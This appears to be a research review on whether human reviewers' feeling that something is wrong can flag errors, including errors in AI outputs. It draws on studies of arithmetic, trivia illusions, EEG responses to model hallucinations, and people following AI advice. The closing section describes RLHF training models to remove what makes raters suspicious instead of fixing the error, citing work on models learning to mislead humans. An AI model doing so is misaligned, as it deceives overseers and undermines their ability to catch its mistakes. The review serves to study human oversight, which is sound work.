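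The researchers analysed data from 28 of the 30 participants, because two had skipped the questions about the feeling. Participants ran out of time on about 24% of trials, which the researchers excluded. They got 74% of the rest right. On average, each person reported a feeling of error about 30 times, after 21% of their answers.

Fernandez Cruz and colleagues report a gamma correlation of 0.74 between feeling and error. By their description, they calculated it by counting the trials on which the feeling matched the outcome, rather than by comparing pairs of trials in the usual way. If so, the two matched on about 87% of trials. Because 74% of answers were right, a participant who never reported the feeling would have matched on 74% of trials and scored 0.48, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Combining the correlation with the other averages suggests that the feeling followed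 roughly two thirds of errors and only about one in 18 right answers. Those rates give a d' of about 2 for telling one's own errors from correct answers, which is very good for a judgement made in two seconds.

The feeling also varied in degree. When participants said they had no feeling of error, their average confidence was 5.1 out of 6 if the answer was right and 3.4 if it was wrong. So many of the errors that people failed to report had still left some doubt, which a yes-or-no question about the feeling can miss. This difference in confidence is the study's closest result to incremental validity, because it concerns answers that people had not reported as errors.

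Participants took about 1.63 seconds to give a right answer and 1.64 seconds to give a wrong one, so they could not have recognised their errors from speed alone. Difficulty also contributed to the feeling of error. In the triplet 25, 31 and 35, for example, the middle number is only one away from the true midpoint of 30. Such near misses produced about twice as many feelings of error as triplets whose middle number was further off. This was true even for triplets that participants answered correctly, so some of the false alarms were reactions to a hard item.

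Participants were slower to answer the question about the feeling after an error than after a correct answer. Fernandez Cruz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were still checking the sum. They acknowledge that the delay could have another cause, because errors were fairly rare and people slow down after any rare event.

Gamma was 0.79 for triplets with a wrong middle number and 0.67 for those with a correct one, which participants found harder. The researchers excluded engineers, mathematicians and physicists because the task might have been too easy for them. The result therefore applies to people with ordinary arithmetic skills working under severe time pressure, and it doesn't show whether greater skill would make the feeling more accurate.

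### Producing an answer and choosing one

In *Feelings of error in reasoning*, Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini measured feelings of error in Italian students using a version of the bat-and-ball problem, with a stamp and an envelope for half of the students. After each problem, the students filled in a questionnaire, adapted from one for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and scored from 0 to 24, about an unpleasant sense of not having done the task as they should. In the first study the students worked out their own answer, and in the second they chose between 5 cents and 10 cents.

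| Task | Solved correctly | Average score after a wrong answer | Average score after a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an answer (145 students) | 30% | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Choose between two given answers (148 students) | 34% | 14.2 | 11.3 |

When students produced their own answers, those who were wrong felt much more uneasy than those who were right. If the unease scores were roughly normally distributed, their AUROC for telling wrong students from right ones was about 0.88. It fell to about 0.66 when students chose between two given answers. Students who chose the right answer felt more uneasy than those who had worked it out themselves, and students who chose the wrong answer felt less uneasy than those who had produced a wrong one. Gangemi and colleagues think this is because seeing the intuitive answer on the page made it seem familiar, which made the correct one look more doubtful.

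Each student attempted only one tricky problem, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got it wrong might have been more inclined to doubt themselves. But on an easy control problem, which nearly everyone solved, both groups had similarly low scores of around 2 or less. Students who got the tricky problem right still had far higher scores for it than for the easy one, so some of the feeling came from the trickiness of the problem, whether or not the answer was right.

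The second study is more relevant to oversight, because overseers judge answers they did not produce. It still differs from the real task, in which the overseer usually sees one answer rather than a pair. Gangemi and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether students were reporting a lingering impression or one that the questionnaire had suggested.

These high scores for wrong answers are hard to reconcile with the high confidence that Mata found on the same sort of problem, and with earlier work by Thompson in which the feeling of rightness had little relation to accuracy. Fernandez Cruz and colleagues suggest that the wording of the question explains the difference. People may overlook their errors when asked how right they feel, but may look for them when asked whether something went wrong. If so, an organisation that wants to use its reviewers' unease should ask about it directly instead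 of inferring it from their confidence.

### Brain responses to errors

Electrodes on the scalp pick up two brain signals after errors in quick tasks. The error-related negativity peaks over the front and centre of the head, between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the wrong key press. The error positivity is strongest further back and peaks between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the press. Correct key presses produce a smaller negativity and no error positivity. Researchers have traced both signals mainly to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that is active when responses conflict.

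The negativity comes so early that many researchers thought it was automatic and did not depend on awareness. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that it was just as large for errors people failed to report as for errors they reported. Shalgi and Deouell count eleven later studies with the same result, including some of their own. But six other studies found a larger response to reported errors. If unnoticed errors do produce this response, the brain registers more errors than people can feel.

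Shalgi and Deouell think the conflict arose because people differ in how sure they must be before they report an error. A cautious participant who half suspects a mistake will say nothing, and the researcher will count the error as unnoticed. To separate suspected errors from unnoticed ones, Shalgi and Deouell had people judge whether each response was correct and then bet money on that judgement. When people made an error but bet heavily that they were right, the negativity was no larger than after a correct response. When they were unsure, it was of intermediate size whether or not they had made an error.

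On this evidence, the early brain response follows how strongly a person suspects an error, and the brain does not unconsciously detect errors the person doesn't suspect. The half-suspected errors that Shalgi and Deouell describe also appear in the arithmetic experiment, where people denied having a feeling of error and then gave low confidence ratings. The argument is not conclusive, because Shalgi and Deouell had taken a side in the dispute they were reviewing, and the opposing studies had found a clear response to unreported errors.

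### What the feeling leads people to do

Most of these theories treat the feeling as an assessment of one's own thinking. Cortial, Prado and Caparos (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual-Process Reasoning*, argue that such theories neglect the feeling's emotional side. The authors propose that the unpleasantness of feelings of error and uncertainty helps trigger deliberation.

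Petrova (2026), in *Why thinking hard feels bad*, describes two experiments in which participants judged whether short arguments were logically valid. In some arguments, logic conflicted with common knowledge, as when a true conclusion did not follow from the premises. Participants reported more doubt about these arguments, measured by how blocked, confused and uncomfortable they felt. In the second experiment, they answered within three seconds, rated their doubt, and then had unlimited time to answer again. Those who felt more doubt spent longer on the second attempt and changed their answer more often.

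The results fit the proposal, but they don't show that the unpleasantness causes the rethinking. Noticing a conflict could cause both. The doubt measure also relies on self-report, and the experiments used only one type of puzzle.

People may also feel that an answer is wrong and not change it. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford argue in *Rationally Irrational* that someone who detects an error weighs the likely benefit of correcting it against the effort, and may decide against it. An uncorrected error is therefore poor evidence that the person didn't feel something was wrong.

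### What the participants already knew

In nearly all of these tasks, people knew enough to answer correctly. Participants in the arithmetic experiment could have found the midpoint of 25 and 35 with a few more seconds. *Do we debias ourselves?* (2019) points out that the bat-and-ball problem needs only algebra that most educated adults practised at school.

Having the knowledge did not mean people could easily use it. Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, told half their participants whether their answers to bat-and-ball problems were correct. On average, this helped no more than seeing the problems again. The few people who improved had shown stronger signs of conflict beforehand, slowing down more on the tricky versions.

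Age differences may also indicate that knowledge matters. De Neys and colleagues repeated their confidence experiment with adolescents and found that confidence fell by about 10 points in those aged around 16, but by only 4 points in those around 13. They attribute the difference to the ability to monitor conflict, which develops slowly. The younger group may also have understood probability less well, which would have left them with less knowledge to conflict with the stereotype.

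Shalgi and Deouell call an error a slip if the person had the information needed to respond correctly, as when someone mistypes a familiar word, and a mistake if the person lacked it, as when someone guesses at the spelling of a word they have never seen. A person can in principle detect any slip, but whatever information was missing when they made a mistake is also missing when they check it. In Fleming and Daw's model, the confidence variable for a mistake would contain almost no information about the right answer, so a low correlation with the decision variable would not help the person detect the error. For this reason, Shalgi and Deouell discuss brain responses only for slips.

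## Does the feeling also respond to mistakes in what a model has produced?

The experiments on arithmetic and reasoning concern people's own errors, whereas an overseer reads work that may already contain a model's errors. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people read questions containing a false word, checked a model's descriptions of pictures, reviewed an AI's scores, or watched a robot at work. Few of these studies asked people directly whether something felt wrong, so in most of them the feeling has to be inferred from confidence, agreement, brain activity or behaviour.

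### Readers who miss a false word

Most people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. If a false word is similar enough to the true one, overseers can likewise accept a statement they know enough to reject.

*Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) tested whether people who miss the false word still feel some doubt. In the first experiment, 100 Americans answered 20 trivia questions, half of which contained a false word. The options were the answer to the original question ("two"), another answer ("three"), "Don't know", and a statement that the question could not be answered in this form. The last option was correct for questions with a false word, and the instructions warned that some questions were impossible to answer.

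Participants first answered within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left little room for deliberate thought. They rated their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100%, then answered the same question again with no time limit. They noticed 20% of the false words on the first attempt and 36% on the second.

The second experiment, with another 100 people, cut the time limit to four seconds and used a harder pattern. In the third, half of the 200 participants saw false words that were similar to the true one, such as Moses for Noah, and the other half saw less similar ones, such as Goliath. The table shows the answers people gave under time pressure.

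| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3, close substitute | Experiment 3, distant substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False words noticed | 20% | 13% | 14% | 29% |
| Confidence after missing a false word | 72% | 71% | 74% | 73% |
| Confidence after correctly answering an undistorted question | 90% | 87% | 89% | 89% |

People who missed the false word were 15 to 18 percentage points less confident than people who correctly answered an ordinary question. Most of them had in effect accepted a faulty question, so this comes close to testing incremental validity. But they were rating their own answers, and a reader can doubt the answer "two" without suspecting the name "Moses".

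Beucler and colleagues explain the doubt as a conflict between two intuitions, much as De Neys does for the bat-and-ball problem. The question brings "two" to mind, but it also weakly activates the memory of Noah. On this account, people who miss Goliath should feel more doubt than people who miss Moses, because the mismatch is greater. In the experiment, however, participants who missed distant substitutes lost about as much confidence as those who missed close ones, although participants noticed the distant ones twice as often.

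The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more, so a smaller effect is possible. The people who missed Goliath may also have been those the mismatch affected least, since others had already noticed it. Comparisons between individual questions gave mixed results. In the first experiment, people were more confident in their errors on questions where the false word was harder to spot. The second experiment showed no reliable relationship, and the relationship in the third disappeared when the researchers left out "Don't know" answers.

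### How much of the doubt comes from the false word?

The design largely rules out harder questions as the reason for the lower confidence, because each question appeared with the false word for some participants and with the true word for others. But the comparison includes only the undistorted questions that people answered correctly. In the first experiment, they got 11% of the undistorted questions wrong, with an average confidence of only 40%. Someone who has no idea how many animals went on the ark drops out of the comparison group if they see "Noah", but counts as having missed the false word if they see "Moses" and choose "three" or "Don't know". Such answers made up 14% of the misses.

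The published averages allow a rough correction. Suppose that false words had no effect on the confidence of people who missed them. Their confidence should then match that of everyone who saw the undistorted questions, whether they answered correctly or not, after removing a share equal to the people who noticed the false word. In the first experiment, that would be about 82%. The actual figure was 72%, so about 10 points of the 18-point drop remain after the correction. About 10 points also remain in each of the other two experiments. Beucler and colleagues also found that the drop persisted when they excluded "Don't know" answers.

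Most of the doubt was about errors that people later corrected. The next table shows average confidence in the first answer, converted from the estimates of the researchers' statistical model. These figures are lower than the raw averages.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted question, answered correctly both times | 80% | 77% |
| False word missed both times | 76% | 73% |
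| False word missed at first, then noticed | 45% | 46% |

Participants in the first experiment missed 63% of the false words both times, and their confidence in those cases was only about 4 points below normal. That difference was no longer statistically significant without the "Don't know" answers. Participants had been far less confident about the 17% that they missed at first but noticed the second time. Some of those first answers may have been a hasty "Don't know", which would also lower the average. Still, the pattern suggests that doubt is most useful when people get a second look, and that people feel little doubt about the errors they miss twice.

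### Brain responses to a model's false descriptions

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a model had made. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that can describe images, to write about a set of photographs. For each of 60 photographs, they selected one false sentence and one correct sentence from the model's description, giving 120 sentences. A false sentence might name an object that was not there or give the wrong number of people. The researchers used GPT-4 to screen out sentences that contradicted common knowledge, so that readers could spot an error only by comparing the sentence with the picture.

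The 27 participants, mostly students, looked at a picture for six seconds. After it disappeared, they read a sentence one word at a time, then said whether it matched the picture. Electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity throughout (electroencephalography, or EEG).

Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They recognised between 86% and 91% of the hallucinations, depending on the type. At these rates, the average participant missed about seven of the 60 false sentences and wrongly rejected about 12 of the 60 correct ones, which gives a d' of about 2.

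Zhu and colleagues compared brain responses to hallucinated words that participants recognised, hallucinated words they missed, and correct words in sentences they accepted. Recognised hallucinations produced larger responses than correct words in every period the researchers examined, from 50 to 750 milliseconds after the word appeared. Two of these responses, the N400 and the P600, are well known from earlier research on reading. The N400 peaks at around 400 milliseconds and grows when a word does not fit its context. The P600 comes later and is associated with reanalysing a sentence.

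Brain responses to missed hallucinations did not differ significantly from responses to correct words in any of the four periods or seven brain regions. If unnoticed errors still caused unease, one might expect some difference.

The researchers also trained computer programs, called decoders, to classify words from the EEG. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for single words across three decoders, each trained and tested on EEG data from the same person. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

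| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Recognised hallucinations and correct words | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Missed hallucinations and correct words | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Recognised and missed hallucinations | 0.49 to 0.55 |

The high scores in the first row are less useful for oversight than they look. Participants rejected all the sentences with recognised hallucinations and accepted all the correct ones, so the decoders may have detected the verdict rather than the error. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to include correct sentences that participants wrongly rejected. A decoder that detects only verdicts has no incremental validity, because an employer could ask the overseer for the verdict.

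### How strong is the null result?

The last row of the table is a reason to distrust the middle row. The decoders could not separate missed hallucinations from either correct words or recognised hallucinations, which suggests that they learned almost nothing about missed hallucinations. If the brain had treated missed hallucinations like correct words, the decoders should have separated them from recognised hallucinations about as well as they separated correct words from recognised hallucinations. If it had treated them like recognised hallucinations, the decoders should have separated them from correct words.

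The likely cause is a shortage of examples. Each person missed the hallucination in only about seven sentences, so a decoder can do well in training by ignoring those sentences. Most decoders almost never flagged a missed hallucination when the alternative was a correct word, and they labelled nearly everything as recognised when the alternative was a recognised hallucination.

The direct comparison of brain responses has the same weakness, since an average over seven sentences is noisy. Zhu and colleagues estimate that their study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, and conclude that no medium or large effect exists. In a standard two-sided test with 27 people, the effect would have to be about 0.56 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detection. By either estimate, there could be a smaller effect, and an 80% chance of detection does not rule out a medium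 one.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest that people may subconsciously register the conflict in hallucinations they miss. Their reason is that the N400 did not differ significantly between missed and recognised hallucinations. But that difference narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.057 in five of the seven brain regions. In the same period, the difference between missed hallucinations and correct words was far from significant, with corrected p-values between 0.67 and 0.90. If the N400 had reflected the conflict, it should have differed between missed hallucinations and correct words. The data are therefore evidence against the suggestion, but too weak to refute it.

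### Can both results be right?

The trivia experiments found doubt after missed errors, while the EEG study found no sign that the brain had registered them. But the studies measured different things. In the EEG study, Zhu and colleagues asked only for a yes or no, so a participant who accepted a false sentence with serious misgivings looks the same in their data as one who had none. They also analyzed the EEG for only the first 800 milliseconds after each word appeared, and doubt could arise later, while the participant was deciding.

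They may also have studied different kinds of missed errors. Most people who overlook "Moses" know the story of Noah, which can conflict with the question. Someone who did not notice how many people were in a photograph has nothing to compare with the model's count. In Shalgi and Deouell's terms, overlooking "Moses" is a slip and missing the wrong count is a mistake, and we would expect people to sense only slips.

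The most convincing explanation comes from the trivia data. Participants in the EEG study gave one final verdict with no reported time limit, so their misses most resemble the false words that trivia participants missed both times. Confidence for those words was only about 4 points below normal. An effect that small could easily go undetected in an EEG study with seven misses per person. If this explanation is right, both studies suggest that people feel little or no unease about errors they miss despite reading carefully. Adding a confidence rating to the EEG task would test this directly.

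### Experts reviewing an AI's scores

EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, pacing and use of examples. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether experts would notice when the system was wrong. Twelve experts, all with university degrees and teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

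The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They compared 26 planted errors with 80 scores that were within a point of a reference score set by one of the researchers.

Average agreement was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the correct scores. Low agreement, as a measure of suspicion, distinguished planted errors from correct scores with an AUROC of 0.77. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d' of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

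The AUROC of 0.77 covers all the scores, including errors the experts had openly rejected, so it does not show incremental validity. The published rates allow a rough estimate with those errors left out. If every rating of a planted error is paired with every rating of a correct score, only the planted error was flagged with a 1 or 2 in about 40% of the pairs, and neither score was flagged in about half. For the AUROC to reach 0.77, the planted error must have had the lower rating in roughly 70% of the pairs where neither was flagged, counting ties as half. So the experts' milder reservations still seem to have carried some information, although the unflagged ratings include 3, the midpoint of the scale, which is not a clear acceptance.

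The 0.77 should not be read as the accuracy of unease. The experts had already scored the same videos, so they could disagree with the AI simply because its score was far from their own. That would be a specific objection rather than unexplained unease, and it would also account for their catching larger errors more often. The researchers also used only errors that experts could verify from the video alone and on which the experts' own scores were not too divided. They excluded six unaltered scores on which the AI was more than a point off. These choices make the two groups easier to separate than they would be in ordinary work.

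One of the videos contained a real error of the kind they left out. Its narrator placed DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, although replication happens before meiosis begins. EduPanel flagged the error, but all 12 experts, scoring the video on their own, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge.

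Experts revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people can detect a problem without acting on it. But an expert who thinks the AI's score is wrong has no reason to change a score they gave independently, so keeping their own score was often the right response. The test would be more informative if experts had to decide whether to release the AI's score.

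### Mistakes people can see

People react much more consistently when a machine's mistake happens in front of them. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed the 49 people who used it. The robot was programmed to make occasional errors, such as forgetting the cup, and it also made some unplanned ones. People visibly reacted to 42 of the 43 errors by smiling, talking, leaning in for a better look or trying to help.

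That is a hit rate of 98%, but it is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. People smiled after 60% of the errors, but they also smiled at some other point in 62% of the visits. Some reactions were more specific to errors. People tried to help the robot after 44% of the errors and grimaced after 21%, and the researchers recorded neither behaviour at other times. Some users also mistook correct actions for errors, such as the robot's deliberately tight grip on a cup. Others reacted when the robot succeeded at something it had previously got wrong.

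In an earlier laboratory study, *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot that used such reactions to detect its own errors. Software monitored the user's face and speech. When it detected a possible reaction while the robot was moving or just afterwards, the robot paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" The question helped filter out false alarms. In a test with 28 people, this system detected errors faster than one that waited for users to report them.

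Brain signals can play a similar role. People who watch a robot do something unexpected produce error-related potentials, which resemble the brain's responses to their own mistakes. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used these signals to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability that a stretch of EEG contained an error response, and the arm received a reward of 1 minus that probability, combined with rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

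Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% when it had a detailed reward designed by hand and none when the only feedback was for success and collisions. The decoder was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people, so even a fairly noisy signal was useful. However, the EEG came from an existing recording of 12 people who had watched a different robot, and nobody watched the simulated arm. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn from such signals, but it doesn't show whether people would have noticed this robot's mistakes.

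Robot errors like these are easy to notice because the viewer already knows what should happen. Anyone waiting for coffee knows that the cup belongs under the machine. When it isn't there, they can say what is wrong, so they usually have an objection rather than a feeling of unease. But an incorrect count in a picture description looks just like a correct one, and readers will notice it only if they remember the picture well enough.

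People also tend to get more than one chance to notice a visible error. When the coffee robot did not recover from an error at once, its next steps often made the problem more obvious. In one case it dropped a coffee capsule, made the movements of inserting it anyway, and brewed plain water. The user first said "Oh no", then explained why there would be no coffee. A false sentence in a summary, however, may have no visible consequence until someone relies on it.

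The way researchers count errors can make detection look even easier. Stiber and colleagues measured their laboratory system against the errors that users said they had noticed and excluded anyone who reported none. This makes sense for a system that relies on human reactions, but it leaves out the errors nobody noticed, the ones an overseer most needs help with.

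## How can an AI's answer quiet the feeling when the answer is wrong?

In the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, Monica drives a blue Toyota. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked the language model Step 3.5 Flash which vehicle she drives. It answered that she has a 2007 Fiat 500 and called the car a notable part of her "practical and resourceful nature". Someone who has not seen the film would find nothing odd in this answer.

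The answer is well written and sounds certain, and either quality can make it seem true. The reader also sees it before trying to remember the film, so they may never form a conflicting view of their own. Other wrong answers cause no unease because the model left something out, so the reader has nothing on the page to react to.

### Polished wording and a confident tone

A person who names the year and model of a car in a film has usually looked it up or remembers the scene well, so the detail is a fair sign that they are right. A language model can write an equally detailed sentence without having the fact. Fluency, which makes people's own answers feel right, may therefore make a model's wrong answer feel right too. Tone can also mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that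 were assertive, flattering or long.

Many systems now show the text a model produces while working toward an answer, called a reasoning trace, or a summary of it. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people find errors. They gave 559 people ten logic problems like those used in American law school admissions, along with an AI assistant that was right on five of them. One group saw only the assistant's answer, another saw a full trace and could then click to reveal the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. After each problem, participants rated their confidence in their own final answer.

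| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points | 19 | 27 | 22 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The AUROC for participants' confidence in their own final answers was only slightly above chance in all three groups and did not differ statistically significantly between them. Traces therefore did not help people sense which of their answers were wrong. People who saw full traces also solved fewer problems and did not notice that they had done worse.

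The poor result for full traces may have another cause, because the traces came from gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote. The comparison between the other two groups is cleaner because they used the same model. Adding a summary raised trust in the AI from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale but did not improve scores or AUROC.

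Fernandes and colleagues think fluency explains much of why people overestimated their scores. In their data, people who found the interaction more interesting and exciting overestimated more. But this is only a correlation, and an interesting interaction isn't necessarily easy to read. A direct test would show people the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy versions, and in confident and hesitant ones.

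### An answer instead of "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues studied what happens when an answer is available to people who would otherwise admit that they don't know. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions each about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI's advice would usually be wrong.

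In Study 1a, half the participants could ask Step 3.5 Flash each question. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced the live model with wrong answers it had given earlier. Studies 2 to 4 added a version in which participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, a reminder of these payoffs appeared with every question. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically.

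| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people), no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people), no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people), no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
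| 4, with stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped declining to answer, and they got far fewer questions right. If they had used the AI only for questions they could not answer, their number of correct answers would not have fallen, so some of them must have replaced an answer they knew, or could have worked out, with the model's wrong one.

Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without stakes, people without AI reported an average confidence of 30, close to their actual accuracy of 28%. People with AI reported an average of 76, though they got only 10% right. Some of the rise comes from fewer people declining, because those who decline presumably report little confidence. But even if everyone who declined had reported zero, the average for the remaining answers without AI would have been only about 36.

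Financial stakes helped somewhat. Participants with stakes asked for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3), and those with AI got more answers right. In Studies 3 and 4, participants with stakes also declined about six percentage points more often. The researchers found no difference in this increase between participants with and without AI, though they had predicted a smaller increase with AI.

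Under these rules, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with AI and stakes in Study 2 had an average confidence of 74, so answering made sense given what they believed. They were right only 17% of the time, which implies an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions. Participants without AI lost about 8 cents.

When advice appeared automatically in Study 4, the results were much the same as when people had to ask for it. An AI-generated summary at the top of search results could therefore affect an overseer who had not chosen to consult an AI.

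The experiments are limited evidence about unease because they measured whether people declined to answer, and someone can feel uneasy about an answer and still submit it, especially when there is no penalty for being wrong. The researchers counted a hesitant "green?" as an answer. The confidence ratings are closer to unease, but only Study 2 collected them. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, the experiments also can't show whether people doubted wrong advice more than right advice.

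The questions covered only film trivia. Marcoccia and colleagues used Step 3.5 Flash, which was not among the strongest models available, because it got almost every question wrong and was easy to build into the survey. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all got the question about Monica's car wrong but were often right on the others. The results therefore show how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how often they would receive one.

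### Following the model without trying the problem

People solving the bat-and-ball problem may feel some doubt because a second intuition conflicts with their first. A person who reads the model's answer before trying the problem may never have that second intuition. In Fleming and Daw's terms, they would then lose the separate evaluation that could have revealed the error.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They tested it in three experiments with 1,372 people and seven trick questions similar to the bat-and-ball problem. Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

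In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 46% of the questions right. Those with access got 71% right when the assistant was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and then followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with access reported more confidence in their answers overall (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when the assistant gave them more wrong answers.

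The wrong answers in these experiments were especially easy to accept. They were the answers that most people think of first, so the assistant often confirmed a participant's own intuition. People would probably reject an arbitrary wrong number more often.

In the third experiment, some participants were paid for each correct answer and told immediately whether they had been right. For the questions on which participants consulted the assistant, the rates at which they rejected its wrong and right answers give an approximate d' for each group.

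| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 7% | 0.6 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |

With payment and feedback, participants rejected twice as many wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Many evidently had the ability to find the errors but had not been using it. Even with payment and feedback, participants followed more than half of the wrong answers.

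Time pressure had the opposite effect. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one 20% of the time. With a limit of 30 seconds per question, they did so only 6% of the time.

In the third experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer. Average confidence was about the same whether the assistant was set to be right or wrong, which suggests that its errors caused no extra doubt. But these averages include questions on which people never opened the assistant, and so never saw its error. They also include people who rejected the wrong answer and were confident in their own, which could hide lower confidence among those who followed it. Testing whether unease helps predict error beyond what other measures already predict would require comparing confidence in right and wrong answers only where people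 followed the assistant.

When the assistant was available, people's confidence did help predict whether they were right. Each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, after the researchers controlled for whether the assistant was correct. People may have based their confidence on how well they understood the question, which would not tell them that the assistant had made a mistake.

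Some people still try to solve the problem themselves. In the reasoning-trace experiment, 21% of participants who saw full traces and 29% of those who saw summaries said they formed their own answer first and then compared it with the model's. One said they reasoned through the problem while the model was still working. Fernandes and colleagues did not report whether these participants were better at catching the model's errors.

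### Errors that leave nothing on the page

A model's plan for a camping trip may contain only sensible steps and still fail because it leaves out an essential one. A reader who checks each step will find nothing wrong. To notice the gap, they need their own idea of what the plan should contain, and reading the model's plan may stop them from forming one.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) tested this with plans for four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. The researchers removed a key step from GPT-4's plan for each event. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan while writing their own. The missing step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who chose to see the AI's plan and in 30% of the plans by people who did not.

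People who asked for advice were already less confident in their planning, so they might have missed the step anyway. A second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning 300 people to receive advice or not. This time the researchers removed three steps from each plan. People with advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for those without it. The difference is smaller than in the first study, but here the advice must have caused it.

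The advice still improved the plans overall. Plans written with it covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% without it. Most people who had no advice also missed the removed steps, so the AI's plan led only a minority to miss something they would otherwise have remembered. GPT-4 wrote the AI's plans and also did all the scoring, which adds some uncertainty to these figures.

Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in the AI, even though its plans were incomplete. Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that it raised people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence is weaker. At an average level of starting self-confidence, their statistical model shows no difference between people who received advice and people who did not. Among those who received advice, self-confidence after the task depended less on self-confidence before it. This is consistent with the advice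 raising self-confidence in people who had been unsure of themselves and lowering it in those who had been more certain.

The researchers attribute the missing steps to people not checking the AI's output thoroughly. But careful reading would have helped little, because everything in the plan was reasonable. People would have had to list the steps themselves and compare their list with the plan. The researchers did not ask whether anyone felt that the plan was incomplete, so a few participants may have felt this without being able to name the missing step.

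### Training on human approval

Training can also make a model's errors less likely to cause unease. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to score well on those predictions. Raters will probably give a low rating to an output that makes them uneasy. The model can improve its score by correcting the error or by removing whatever made the raters suspicious. Raters who cannot see the error will reward both changes equally.

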